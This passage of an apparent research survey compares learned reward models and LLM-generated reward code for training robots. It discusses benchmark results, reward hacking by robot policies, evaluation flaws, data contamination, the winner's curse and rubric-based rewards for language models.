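In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted to use failed attempts without having to score each one. (The survey's first author is a different Liang.) It is hard to score an attempt in which a robot lifts a cup, drops it and tries again, but much easier to judge that a successful attempt was better.

Their model, also built on the 4B version of Qwen3-VL, has three outputs: the progress at each frame, the probability that the task is done, and a judgement of which of two videos did better. It learns all three together by minimising the sum of their errors:

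$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

For progress, the target at frame $t$ of a successful video with $T$ frames is simply $t/T$, so the fourth of eight frames should score 0.5. This target has the weakness of a clock, since it equates progress with time, and the comparisons are there to correct it. They come in three kinds:

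- **Success against failure.** Both videos show the same task, and the model has to prefer the better attempt.
- **Right task against wrong task.** The model receives the instruction for one of the videos and has to prefer that one. The other gets a progress of zero, however skilfully the robot moved.
- **Forward against rewound.** One video runs normally and the other runs partly or wholly backwards, as in ReWiND.

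Liang and colleagues removed one kind at a time. Each removal made the ranking of attempts worse, and removing the rewound videos hurt it most.

The training set has over a million trajectories from 21 robot bodies, along with human videos and simulations. More than 100,000 of the trajectories come from datasets that mix successes and failures. Operators often keep recording after the task is over, so the researchers watched ten videos from each source and marked where the task ended, which took about two minutes per source.

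### New scenes and new robots

For a harder test, Liang and colleagues also recorded new videos at three universities with five kinds of robot, three of which do not appear in Robometer's training data. The table shows the correlation with time in successful videos and how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task. The ranking measure is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing.

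| Model | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| ReWiND, trained on Robometer's data | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

If there are no ties, a ranking score of 0.64 means the model puts 82% of pairs in the right order, and 0.50 means 75%. Robometer's method scores 0.05 higher than RoboReward when both use the same training data and base model. The larger dataset adds another 0.09.

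Two of the older methods were at a disadvantage. Robo-Dopamine was tested without the goal image it normally uses, and ReWiND was designed for small amounts of data. ReWiND's ranking score of 0.01 still suggests that a small network can't learn to judge unfamiliar scenes, even from a million trajectories. The models that can judge them start from a large vision-language model.

Time correlation, the more popular measure, can fail to show that a reward model has improved. A version of Robometer trained on comparisons but not on failed attempts scored 0.95 on time correlation and 0.54 on ranking. Adding the failed attempts raised the ranking score to 0.64 but left the time correlation practically unchanged.

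Robometer scored about as well on unfamiliar robots as on familiar ones, with ranking scores averaging 0.64 on the three unfamiliar robots and 0.65 on the familiar ones. This is the best evidence so far that a reward model can work on a new robot body, which reward code that names particular fingers or joints usually can't do. But the samples are small, with about 30 videos for each of two of the new robots, and the scores for individual robots range from 0.48 to 0.87.

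The videos and scenes in the test are new, but the kinds of task may not be, since the training data already includes folding, stacking and putting objects into containers. In another experiment, the models had to detect failures in 100 attempts at seven tasks, in rooms that were not in Robometer's training data. Robometer averaged 0.81 on a scale where 1 means catching every failure with no false alarms, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward 4B. Its worst score was 0.58 on folding a towel, the first section's example of an unseen task, even though the training data includes folding.

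### Do policies improve?

As with reward code, recordings can't show everything a policy will try during training. Stronger evidence comes from training robots with the reward model's scores and then testing them.

Lee and colleagues used a small robot arm that could already do each task occasionally. They compared RoboReward with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, and with a person who pressed a button when the robot succeeded. Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with RoboReward on a larger arm in a cluttered scene. The table gives success rates over 20 attempts.

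| Task | Before practice | RoboReward | Other reward model | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy monkey on a towel | 5% | 50% | 10% (Gemini) | 75% |
| Pull a drawer open | 10% | 80% | 45% (Gemini) | 90% |
| Move a bowl from a rack to the table | 20% | 55% | 85% (Robometer) | not tested |
| Put corn in a pot, then the lid on | 20% | 20% | 70% (Robometer) | not tested |

With 20 attempts per result, the rise from 10% to 80% is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 80% and 90% could be. In the Robometer experiments, practice took about 40 minutes per task. Robometer also determined when an attempt had succeeded and when to move on to the lid, so people only had to put the objects back.

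RoboReward did badly on the last two tasks because it often gave full marks for the wrong behaviour, such as picking up a different object. The attempt then ended early and the policy learned the mistake. However, RoboReward was trained to grade complete attempts and here had to judge unfinished ones, and Liang and colleagues used its smaller version. Their paper reports that Robometer's success rate was 2.5 times RoboReward's, which is the average of the two tasks' ratios. The ratio of the average success rates is 2.1.

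All of these policies had learned from demonstrations before practice began. The results show that a reward model can turn a policy that sometimes succeeds into one that usually does, which is easier than teaching a skill from scratch. Liang and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on two simulated tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies rewarded by an earlier version of Robometer, which had not trained on those tasks, needed a quarter to a half as much practice as policies given a sparse reward.

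In simulation, Lee and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's score on videos and the quality of the resulting policy. But most of their data points are versions of one model at different stages of training, so the correlation is weak evidence about how to choose between different models.

### Three kinds of output

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, tested that choice by training three separate models from the 8B version of Qwen3-VL. One estimates progress from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, another detects whether the task is complete, and the third picks which of two frames is closer to the goal. All three learned from the order of frames in 24 datasets, without human grades.

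The progress model's average error against those labels is 0.302, down from 0.378 before training. If the test frames are spread evenly over each video, as the training frames are, this is worse than the 0.273 error from giving every frame a score of 0.5. Yet in simulation, where the true state is known, the model's scores distinguished good states from bad ones quite well. A frame's position in a video is a crude label for progress, so a model's scores can differ from it and still be useful.

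Wu and colleagues then used several reward models to improve the same policy on simulated tasks that were not in the training data. The policy started with a success rate of 55.6%.

| Reward used in practice | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Large Reward Models, progress | 58.9% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Large Reward Models, completion | 57.0% |
| Large Reward Models, comparison | 56.6% |
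| Large Reward Models, all three added up | 55.3% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

Training with RoboReward 8B, the most accurate of the 22 models in its own test, left the policy slightly worse than before. (TOPReward uses the probability that an ordinary vision-language model assigns to the answer that the task is complete.) As in the Robometer experiments, RoboReward had to score moments during an attempt instead of the whole attempt, and a model's accuracy in one role may not carry over to the other. The differences are small, though, and even the simulator's own reward added only five percentage points. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so another training run could change how the rewards rank.

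The real-robot experiments used the progress scores more simply. For each of four tasks, the researchers recorded 60 attempts, scored them, copied the best ones several times, discarded the worst, and trained the policy to imitate what was left. This is imitation learning, not reinforcement learning, and the model only has to pick out good attempts. Success rates rose on all four tasks, by 12 to 18 percentage points on three and from 8% to 88% on pulling a tissue out of a box. With scores from the untrained Qwen3-VL, success rates rose on two tasks and fell on two. Success at opening a drawer fell from 47% to 18%, but the tissue task reached 95%, higher than with the trained model.

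### What the camera doesn't show

Lee and colleagues examined mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one video, the gripper misses the handle and the drawer stays shut, but the model gave a score of 5 out of 5. When asked for a description, it generated one in which the fingers closed around the handle and dragged the box. It seems to have described what usually happens when a gripper approaches a handle. In another video, the drawer opens, but the model gave a 2. In a third, the robot holds a toy monkey above a towel without putting it down, and the model gave a 5. In each case, the model identified the objects correctly but got the decisive event wrong.

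Such errors are hard to find in ordinary test sets because movement, elapsed time and success usually go together. The survey by Liang and colleagues therefore includes a new test that separates them, using 1,117 videos of real robots. The test concentrates on four situations: the robot moves but nothing changes, the object ends up in the wrong place, the robot makes progress and then loses it, and the camera does not show the part that matters. Of the 27 reward models tested, the best ranked complete attempts well enough for choosing training data, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than what the robot had achieved.

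RoboReward was good at filtering complete attempts but the worst at noticing lost progress. A version of Robo-Dopamine caught fewer than half of the cases where something fell. Playing videos backwards may not teach a model to notice lost progress well, since a cup being dropped looks nothing like a grasp in reverse.

**Camera angle.** None of the 27 models indicated when a video lacked the view needed to judge the task. They return a score even when, for example, the camera can't see whether the corn is in the pot. Liang and colleagues left one dataset's wrist-camera videos out of Robometer's training because they often did not show the object, but a user with only a wrist camera has to rely on that view.

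Robometer works from images alone, so it can't measure contact forces or grip firmness. It can't penalize a weak grip until the object visibly slips. This matters most for tasks such as inserting a plug or tightening a lid, where a good attempt and a bad one can look identical until the end.

**Spurious cues.** Mistaken scores can also lead to reward hacking. The survey describes the CriticHack experiment, in which training a policy against a fixed reward model raised the policy's success rate but also made it handle the wrong object more often.

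### Matching the purpose instead of the appearance

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) also addresses spurious cues, but in rewards that a robot learns from a few demonstrations. If someone demonstrates packing a paintbrush into a bag, the learned reward may apply only to paintbrushes, even though the person wanted to pack art supplies. When the robot then encounters modelling clay, a method that compares appearance matches the paintbrush to a dish scrubber instead, and one that compares words matches it to a toothbrush.

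GIFT leaves the learned reward alone and changes what goes into it. A language model, GPT-4o, compares the demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes and writes down the purpose that would explain the difference. In a new scene, it decides which objects serve that purpose. The system then treats the clay as if it were the paintbrush and the scrubber as an irrelevant object:

$$\tilde{R}(s') = R\big(f(s')\big)$$

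Here $s'$ is the new situation, $f$ replaces its objects with their counterparts from training, and $R$ is the original reward. $f$ leaves positions unchanged, so $R$ can still measure how close the gripper is to the object.

Amin and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks with over 50 unseen objects. GIFT chose the better of two behaviours more often than the methods based on visual or verbal similarity, and it also worked on a real robot arm.

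GIFT solves only part of the problem. It extends a reward to new objects within a task that someone has demonstrated, but a new task still needs new demonstrations. It also needs another system to name the objects and measure their positions because it doesn't process video itself, so it can't help when the camera misses the decisive moment or a grip is weak. Its result depends on one guess about the demonstrator's purpose. The paintbrush demonstration would also fit a person who wanted only painting supplies, in which case packing the clay would be wrong.

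### What does a new task cost?

RoboReward and Robometer need only a sentence describing the task and a camera pointed at the robot. Eureka needs a simulator, a coded metric and a search that takes up to 400 training runs per task.

Training the Robometer reward model took about two days on four high-end graphics cards. An RF-Agent search on a two-handed task took an average of 40 hours on four cards, so training Robometer uses about as much machine time as one or two such searches, and the training doesn't have to be repeated for the next task.

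Collecting the data takes far more human effort. At one minute each, even 100,000 demonstrations would take people about 1,700 hours to record, and Robometer's training set is ten times that size, although it includes simulated and automatic attempts. People also spent time scoring the RoboArena attempts and checking RoboReward's test set. However, most of these recordings already existed because researchers had made them to train policies. If the model works on thousands of future tasks without further help, the effort per task becomes small.

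A reward model may need some extra training to score new tasks well. On a separate collection of 11,000 recordings of robot failures, Robometer's ranking score was 0.44 without extra training and about 0.80 after fine-tuning on examples from that collection. The fine-tuning fits on one graphics card, but someone has to record and label the attempts.

Reward models are also slow to run. Code computes a reward almost instantly, while the progress model of Wu and colleagues takes 0.36 seconds per answer. They queried it once every ten steps, so their 768,000 training steps needed 76,800 answers, or nearly eight hours if the answers came one at a time. The model that compares two frames takes seven seconds per answer because it writes out its reasoning first, so it would need more than six days for the same number of answers. A policy that learns from scratch on the two-handed benchmark trains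 for 100 million steps. At one answer every ten steps, the progress model would take six weeks to score a single training run, while the whole run takes about an hour with reward code.

For now, reward code suits long training in a simulator, where the state is known and steps are easy to collect. A reward model is better suited to a real robot that already succeeds occasionally, where 10,000 steps of practice are enough and code has no access to the drawer's position.

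## How can anyone tell that a generated reward asks for the right thing?

Reward code and reward models return a number for any behaviour, including behaviour nobody wanted. People usually find out what a reward encourages by training a policy on it and watching videos of the result. Checking one policy takes a person little time, but at ten minutes each, checking the final rewards for 1,000 tasks would take 167 hours, and checking all 400 candidates that Eureka may try for a single task would take 67 hours. If a program writes the rewards but a person still has to watch every result, that person's time limits how many tasks the method can handle.

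In a survey of agents that write programs for robots, Li and colleagues argue that programs are getting easier to write, but good evidence about what they do is still hard to get. Automatic judges help only partly. In one test the survey cites, the best of 13 failure detectors built on vision-language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5. If 20 of 100 trained policies were bad, and such a detector were right 77% of the time on good and bad policies alike, it would flag about 34 policies, about 18 of them good, and miss about five bad ones.

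The success check can also be wrong. The survey cites an analysis of one robot agent's failed attempts. In about a quarter of them, the instruction either never mentioned the success condition or contradicted it.

### From code that runs to behaviour that is right

The weakest evidence for a generated reward is that its code runs. Before training, the system in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* checks that the code parses, defines the right kind of function, and returns finite numbers after one step in the simulator. Checks like these catch the errors that Sun and colleagues describe, such as undefined variables and mismatched matrix sizes, but would not catch the students' cabinet rewards that had the wrong sign on the distance term.

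Checking whether the reward ranks good behaviour above bad gives better evidence, and CARD does this on recorded attempts. The review *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* suggests a more precise test, which changes only whether the object is inside the target area and checks that the reward moves in the right direction. But simple ranking tests may have become too easy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* required each candidate reward to score a scripted expert above a random policy. The test rejected none of roughly 600 candidates and was dropped.

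An invented reward for opening a drawer passes both kinds of check and still fails. It pays 10 for every metre the drawer moves:

$$r_t = 10\,|x_{t+1} - x_t|$$

Here $x_t$ is how far the drawer is open. The mistake is the absolute value, which rewards closing the drawer as well as opening it.

| Behaviour over 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Never touches the drawer | 0 |
| Opens it halfway (0.2 metres) and stops | 2 |
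| Opens it fully (0.4 metres) and stops | 4 |
| Opens and closes it five times, 20 steps per stroke | 40 |

The code runs, and it ranks the first three behaviours correctly. Recorded attempts would probably include only those three, but training a policy on the reward favours the fourth. Discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$ reduces the totals for full opening and shaking to at most 3.6 and 17, but doesn't change their order.

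So the strongest test is to train a policy extensively on the reward and look at what it does. The review also recommends guarantees that come from the form of the reward, such as potential-based shaping. Without the absolute value, for example, the policy would gain nothing by shaking the drawer. Such a guarantee limits the damage from a badly chosen term, but it can't establish that the person wanted the drawer open.

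A reward that passes the training test has passed it only for the actions available at the time. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched without a language model for rewards that help an agent solve small grid puzzles with keys and doors. The rewards give the agent four "needs", which fall when it sees a new view, picks something up, drops it, or opens or closes a door. The agent earns reward when a need falls. With the selected reward, agents learned to get through a locked door, and their success rate averaged 0.829 over all of training.

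Metoyer then added one action that reset all the needs to zero for free and trained new agents on the same reward. Average success fell to 0.136, below that of agents trained on the task reward alone. The search could not screen out this form of reward hacking because the reset action did not exist while the search ran.

### An agent that watches the videos

Eureka's reports to the language model contain only numbers, so a humanoid that pushes a package to its goal can look the same as one that throws it there. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, built a system, RDA, that adds the missing information by having GPT-5 look at the robot. (This is a third group whose first author is named Lee.)

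In one task, a humanoid has to walk up to a package, get behind it and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. GPT-5 takes the instruction, the environment's code and a picture of the scene as input and splits the task into seven subtasks, such as placing both hands on the back of the package. It then writes several candidate rewards, each with a term for every subtask. Each term runs from 0 to 1 and has its own weight.

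RDA trains a policy on each candidate reward and records three of its attempts. For each attempt, GPT-5 receives 20 frames and the values of the reward terms. It describes what the robot did, scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains each score. RDA keeps the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 may then reword one subtask, and it rewrites the reward to fix the problem it found. The search lasts five rounds, with four candidates per round for simpler tasks and eight for humanoids.

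In one round, the humanoid leaned its chest against the box and shoved. The box moved towards the target, but GPT-5 gave the hand-contact subtask only 0.5. It reworded the subtask to require both palms flat on the box throughout, and changed the reward for forward motion to

$$r_{\text{forward}} = \big(1 - e^{-\max(v,\,0)}\big)\,\min(c_L,\, c_R),$$

where $v$ is the box's speed towards the target and $c_L$ and $c_R$ score the left and right hands from 0 to 1. At one metre per second, the old term paid 0.63 however the robot pushed. If one hand scores 0.9 and the other 0.1, the new term pays 0.06.

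The fix is still incomplete because the hand scores in the published code measure how near each hand is to the middle of the box's rear face, not whether it touches the box. A robot could hold both hands close to the box and still push with its chest, and GPT-5 would have to notice that in a later video.

### How much better did the policies follow instructions?

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four whole-body tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoids. Both systems used GPT-5 and the same amount of training. In the table, "alignment" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well videos of the policy matched the instruction. "Success" is measured by each benchmark's own check.

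| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human, dense | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Human, sparse | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

On ManiSkill, one task accounts for RDA's higher success rate. RDA learned to plug a charger into a socket in 67% of attempts, and Eureka never did. On the other 11 tasks, Eureka succeeded slightly more often (95% against 92%).

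The package task gives the clearest evidence that watching the videos improves alignment. RDA and Eureka delivered the package about equally often (1.00 and 0.95), but RDA's alignment was 0.67 and Eureka's was 0.29. In another experiment, on the package and charger tasks, adding video analysis to Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, and then splitting the task into subtasks raised it only to 0.84.

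The alignment ratings all came from GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, rather than from people. It graded five videos from each policy four times on a five-point scale. To reduce bias, Lee and colleagues chose a different model from the one that designed the rewards. However, RDA also picks its rewards using a vision-language model's assessment of videos, so the alignment score favours RDA in much the same way that success rates favour Eureka.

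In HumanoidBench's basketball task, a humanoid has to catch a ball and throw it into a hoop. GPT-4.1 gave RDA's policies the top alignment score, 1.00, although their success rate was 0.00. The benchmark's success check is unlikely to be at fault, because the paper itself reports that the reward for catching discouraged throwing. This task accounts for more than half of RDA's lead over Eureka in average alignment on HumanoidBench. Without it, the averages are 0.60 for RDA and 0.46 for Eureka.

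RDA also still relies on a success check, because GPT-5 reads the success condition in the environment's code and includes a large bonus for meeting it. On one graphics card, RDA takes 20 to 40 hours for a ManiSkill task and 240 to 360 hours for a HumanoidBench task.

### Do benchmark scores match what people see?

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mainly presents BIRD, a common framework for comparing reward-search methods, but it also reports human ratings of the policies those methods trained. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, who watched 257 clips without knowing which method each came from and rated how fully the policy had completed its task. The table compares their ratings with the benchmarks' own scores for the same clips, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

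| Benchmark | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| MuJoCo (simple robots) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (helping a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walk and crawl) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

The two low correlations have opposite causes. In Assistax, where a robot arm does tasks such as scratching a patient's itch, the raters scored the arm more generously than the benchmark did. They saw the arm reach the patient but often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the right spot. Some of the disagreement is therefore the raters' error, and the interval is wide enough that the true correlation could be close to Meta-World's.

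On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter than the benchmark because its reward for walking is flawed. The reward is based on upright posture, forward speed and low effort, which a policy can achieve without walking properly. Nine of the 67 clips earned over 75% of the reward needed for success, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned similar rewards.

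A policy can also score well while doing harm. One policy for scratching an itch did well on Assistax's standard reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. It did badly on a separate Assistax score that reflects what patients would prefer.

These results affect how much we can conclude from the earlier comparisons. A paper that reports generated rewards beating expert rewards on most of a benchmark has shown only that the search raises the benchmark's score. On Meta-World, where Xie and colleagues tested Text2Reward, a higher score usually means that the robot did the task better, but it may not for running robots or tasks that depend on contact force. Ma and colleagues scored Eureka's ant and humanoid by how fast they moved, which is part of what the hopping policy exploited. Nobody has run the same study on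 the benchmarks Eureka used.

Even Meta-World's score has flaws. In BIRD, an attempt counts as a success if it meets Meta-World's success condition at any step, so the policy that shakes the drawer would get a perfect score. Meta-World's handwritten rewards are even less reliable. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), the method that earned the highest reward for opening a door had a relatively low success rate.

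Using a model to rate the policies doesn't yet solve the problem. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, matched the benchmark scores about as closely as the human raters did on poor and middling policies. On high-scoring ones, its average error was about 0.42, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a judge therefore gets less reliable guidance as its policies improve. The model also scored clips that didn't show the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by watching the clips themselves.

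People disagree too, especially about style. The two raters' scores correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot completed the task and 0.54 on whether it did so naturally. If a person cares how the robot does a task, the instruction or the metric has to specify how.

### Has the model seen the answers?

A method may also succeed on many benchmark tasks because its language model was trained on the benchmark's reward code, or on code very like it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of a related field, notes that reward code for simulated robots is on the internet, so models can be expected to write variations of it. A method that depended on this would still be useful for familiar tasks, but its results would be weak evidence that it works on tasks for which nobody has written a reward.

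Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4's training data is unlikely to contain much about Eureka's two benchmarks, because the data ended in September 2021 and both benchmarks came out around that time or later. This argument is reasonable for the benchmarks' exact code but weaker for the tasks, some of which were already old. Faust and colleagues, for instance, were searching for humanoid rewards in 2019.

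The argument also doesn't hold for newer models. Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on the same benchmarks with GPT-4o, and ARBO used a still newer model. By then the human rewards had been public for years, as had the Eureka paper, which prints some of its generated rewards. The BIRD paper acknowledges that information about its benchmarks may have leaked into the models it used.

They compared generated rewards with each benchmark's own reward, which the model had not been shown, using a distance that is 0 when two rewards lead to the same best policies. On Meta-World, the rewards from most methods were about 0.2 away, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. They were already that close in the first round, and revision did not bring them closer. The model could have recalled the benchmark's reward, but two competent descriptions of the same task would also be this close. Rewards closer to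 the benchmark's were not associated with higher scores, so copying it would not obviously have helped.

A direct test would change the names or use a new environment. The nearest published example is the pair of ant tasks that Gao and colleagues invented, which had new goals but used a familiar robot and variables. No study appears to have renamed everything in a known benchmark and rerun a reward search.

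Other fields offer models for such a test:

- **Disguised tasks.** Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, garbled programming and mathematics problems until people could not read them. Language models still solved many of the older ones, but not problems published after their training data ended. That pattern points to memory.
- **New combinations.** *Automatic Design of Optimization Test Problems with Large Language Models* (2026) compared 24 well-known mathematical functions with 24 new blends of them. A model-driven system reproduced the blends better in about 42% of cases, which suggests that it relied little on memory.

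Renaming variables is an imperfect test of whether a model remembers a benchmark, because the model also uses the names to work out what each variable measures. If "door_angle" became "q7", even a model that had never seen the benchmark would do worse. A fairer test would replace names with synonyms, both on the benchmark and on tasks built after the model was trained. If renaming cut success from 80% to 50% on an old benchmark but only from 75% to 70% on new tasks, the extra 25-point drop would be a rough estimate of how much familiarity with the benchmark had contributed.

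*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that even unpublished test problems may end up in training data and so no longer be new to later models. It lists remedies such as hiding the answers, continually changing the tests, and adding marker strings that reveal whether a model has trained on a file.

### The best of many candidates

A search that tries hundreds of rewards will also find some that got lucky. Training results vary with the random seed, so the candidate with the highest score is usually one that is good and also had a good run. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the winner's measured score overstates its true quality, on average:

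$$\text{overstatement} = (1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance in those scores that comes from real differences between candidates rather than luck. The factor $\kappa_K$ grows with the number of candidates $K$. For independent, normally distributed scores, it is about 1.8 for 16 candidates, 2.4 for 80 and 3.0 for 400.

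Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 and half the variance is luck. The best of 400 candidates will then appear to beat the average candidate by 0.30, but its real advantage will be 0.15. With 16 candidates, the overstatement would be 0.09 instead of 0.15. Eureka's later candidates are revisions of earlier ones, so the formula is only approximate there.

Picking the best of many candidates also biases comparisons between methods. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two systems with identical true performance, one of which tried more candidates. When each system reported its best candidate's score on the data used to select it, the score rose with the number of candidates. A reward search with 400 attempts has the same advantage over an expert's single reward if nobody retests the winning reward.

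Metoyer did retest its top candidates by training again on new seeds. The study compared CMA-ES, an algorithm that concentrates its search around promising candidates, with purely random search, giving each method 120 candidates and retesting the top three from each. The scores are average success over the course of training.

| Finalist | Score in the search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES 1 | 0.707 | 0.587 |
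| CMA-ES 2 | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES 3 | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random 1 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random 2 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random 3 | 0.510 | 0.619 |

CMA-ES clearly beat random search on search scores, but on new seeds all three random-search finalists came out ahead. The winner's curse explains why the CMA-ES finalists' scores fell, but not why the random-search finalists' scores rose. The new seeds may have been easier, in which case the CMA-ES search scores were even more inflated than they appear. Metoyer treats the explanation as exploratory.

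Scoring the winning reward again corrects for luck in the search. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) shows that a single fresh score is enough for an unbiased estimate, although one score is noisy. For a reward, this means one more training run after a search that may have used hundreds. Ma and colleagues used five such runs. They reported the best of ten checkpoints from each, which raises the scores, but they did the same for the human rewards. Where retraining is impossible, *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction.

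Retraining the winning reward measures the reliability of that reward but not of the search that found it. The review recommends repeating the search as well, because new calls to the language model may produce much worse rewards, as happened in the ten LEARN-Opt runs.

Researchers can overfit their methods just as a search overfits its rewards. The BIRD researchers tried 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks, then tested the resulting method and a variant on 21 tasks. These two ranked highest, even when the researchers excluded every task used during development. Metoyer went further and published the search rules and planned tests before running any search, so nobody could choose a favourable comparison afterwards.

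New seeds do not help with a flawed metric, because a policy that hops backwards will score well on every seed. Catching such a policy requires a measure that the search never used, like the Assistax score that exposed the dangerous scratching, or a person who watches the policy run. The person can watch a sample. If someone spends ten hours watching 60 of 1,000 finished policies, chosen at random, and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad policies is probably below 5%. Dozens of the policies could still be bad, and the sample does not show which ones.

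## Does automated reward generation also widen the training of language models?

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The agent is the language model, its actions are pieces of text, and the reward is usually a single score for the whole answer, given at the end. Even if the model first spends an hour reading files and editing code, the reward is a score for the finished work.

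The usual learning algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, often 16, and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If four of 16 answers are right and receive a reward of 1, while the rest receive 0, $\hat A_i$ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 receive the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question.

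In mathematics, a short program called a verifier can compare the final number with the known answer, and in coding it can run tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts software tasks by how good the available check is.

| Task | Available check | Reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Write a program from a description | Tests that are cheap to run | Test results |
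| Fix a bug in a large project | Tests that are expensive to run | Test results, supported by cheaper signals |
| Complete a half-written program | Often none, because the code cannot run yet | Similarity to the original code |
| Describe in English what code does | A reference text | Similarity to the reference |

Even in software, exact checking covers only some of the work, and no program can verify medical advice or an essay. For those, someone has to train a judge or write a rubric, a list of graded criteria. A good rubric is specific to one question, so writing rubrics by hand takes expert time for every question, much as writing robot rewards does for every task.

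Rubrics can also help where an exact check exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalize faulty reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### A rubric with points

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria each. In the simplest version, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$), and the reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

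$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The researchers set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

One sample question is whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene. The question also mentions $K_{sp}$, a number that describes how ionic compounds dissolve, and "immulcifiers", presumably emulsifiers. The table applies the paper's rubric to an invented answer: "Ethanol. Boric acid's OH groups form hydrogen bonds with ethanol, which is polar, while benzene is not. Its low $K_{sp}$ in benzene confirms this."

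| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names ethanol as the better solvent | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Explains that polar substances dissolve in polar solvents | 1.0 | Yes | 1.0 |
| Explains what $K_{sp}$ is normally used for | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Explains how "immulcifiers" affect solubility | 0.7 | No | 0 |
| Uses the chemical properties of the acid and solvents | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | 0.9 | No | 0 |
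| Gives further examples or detail | 0.3 | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **5.3** | | **2.7** |

The reward is 2.7/5.3, or 0.51. Without the last sentence, which applies $K_{sp}$ to a compound that isn't ionic, it would be 0.68.

This rubric also has flaws. The language model copied the question's misspelling into it, so an answer can earn points for explaining a substance that doesn't exist. The reference answer is one sentence naming ethanol and would score only 0.36. That score is reasonable because the question asks for an explanation, but it means the model wrote most of the criteria without help from the reference answer.

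The paper's two sample rubrics also word pitfalls in opposite ways. The science rubric describes avoiding the mistake, while the medical one describes making it (failing to mention a risk of the treatment). If the judge takes the wording literally, a positive weight rewards the mistake in the medical rubric, and a negative weight penalizes good answers in the science one. Gunjal and colleagues do not appear to have measured how common such faults are.

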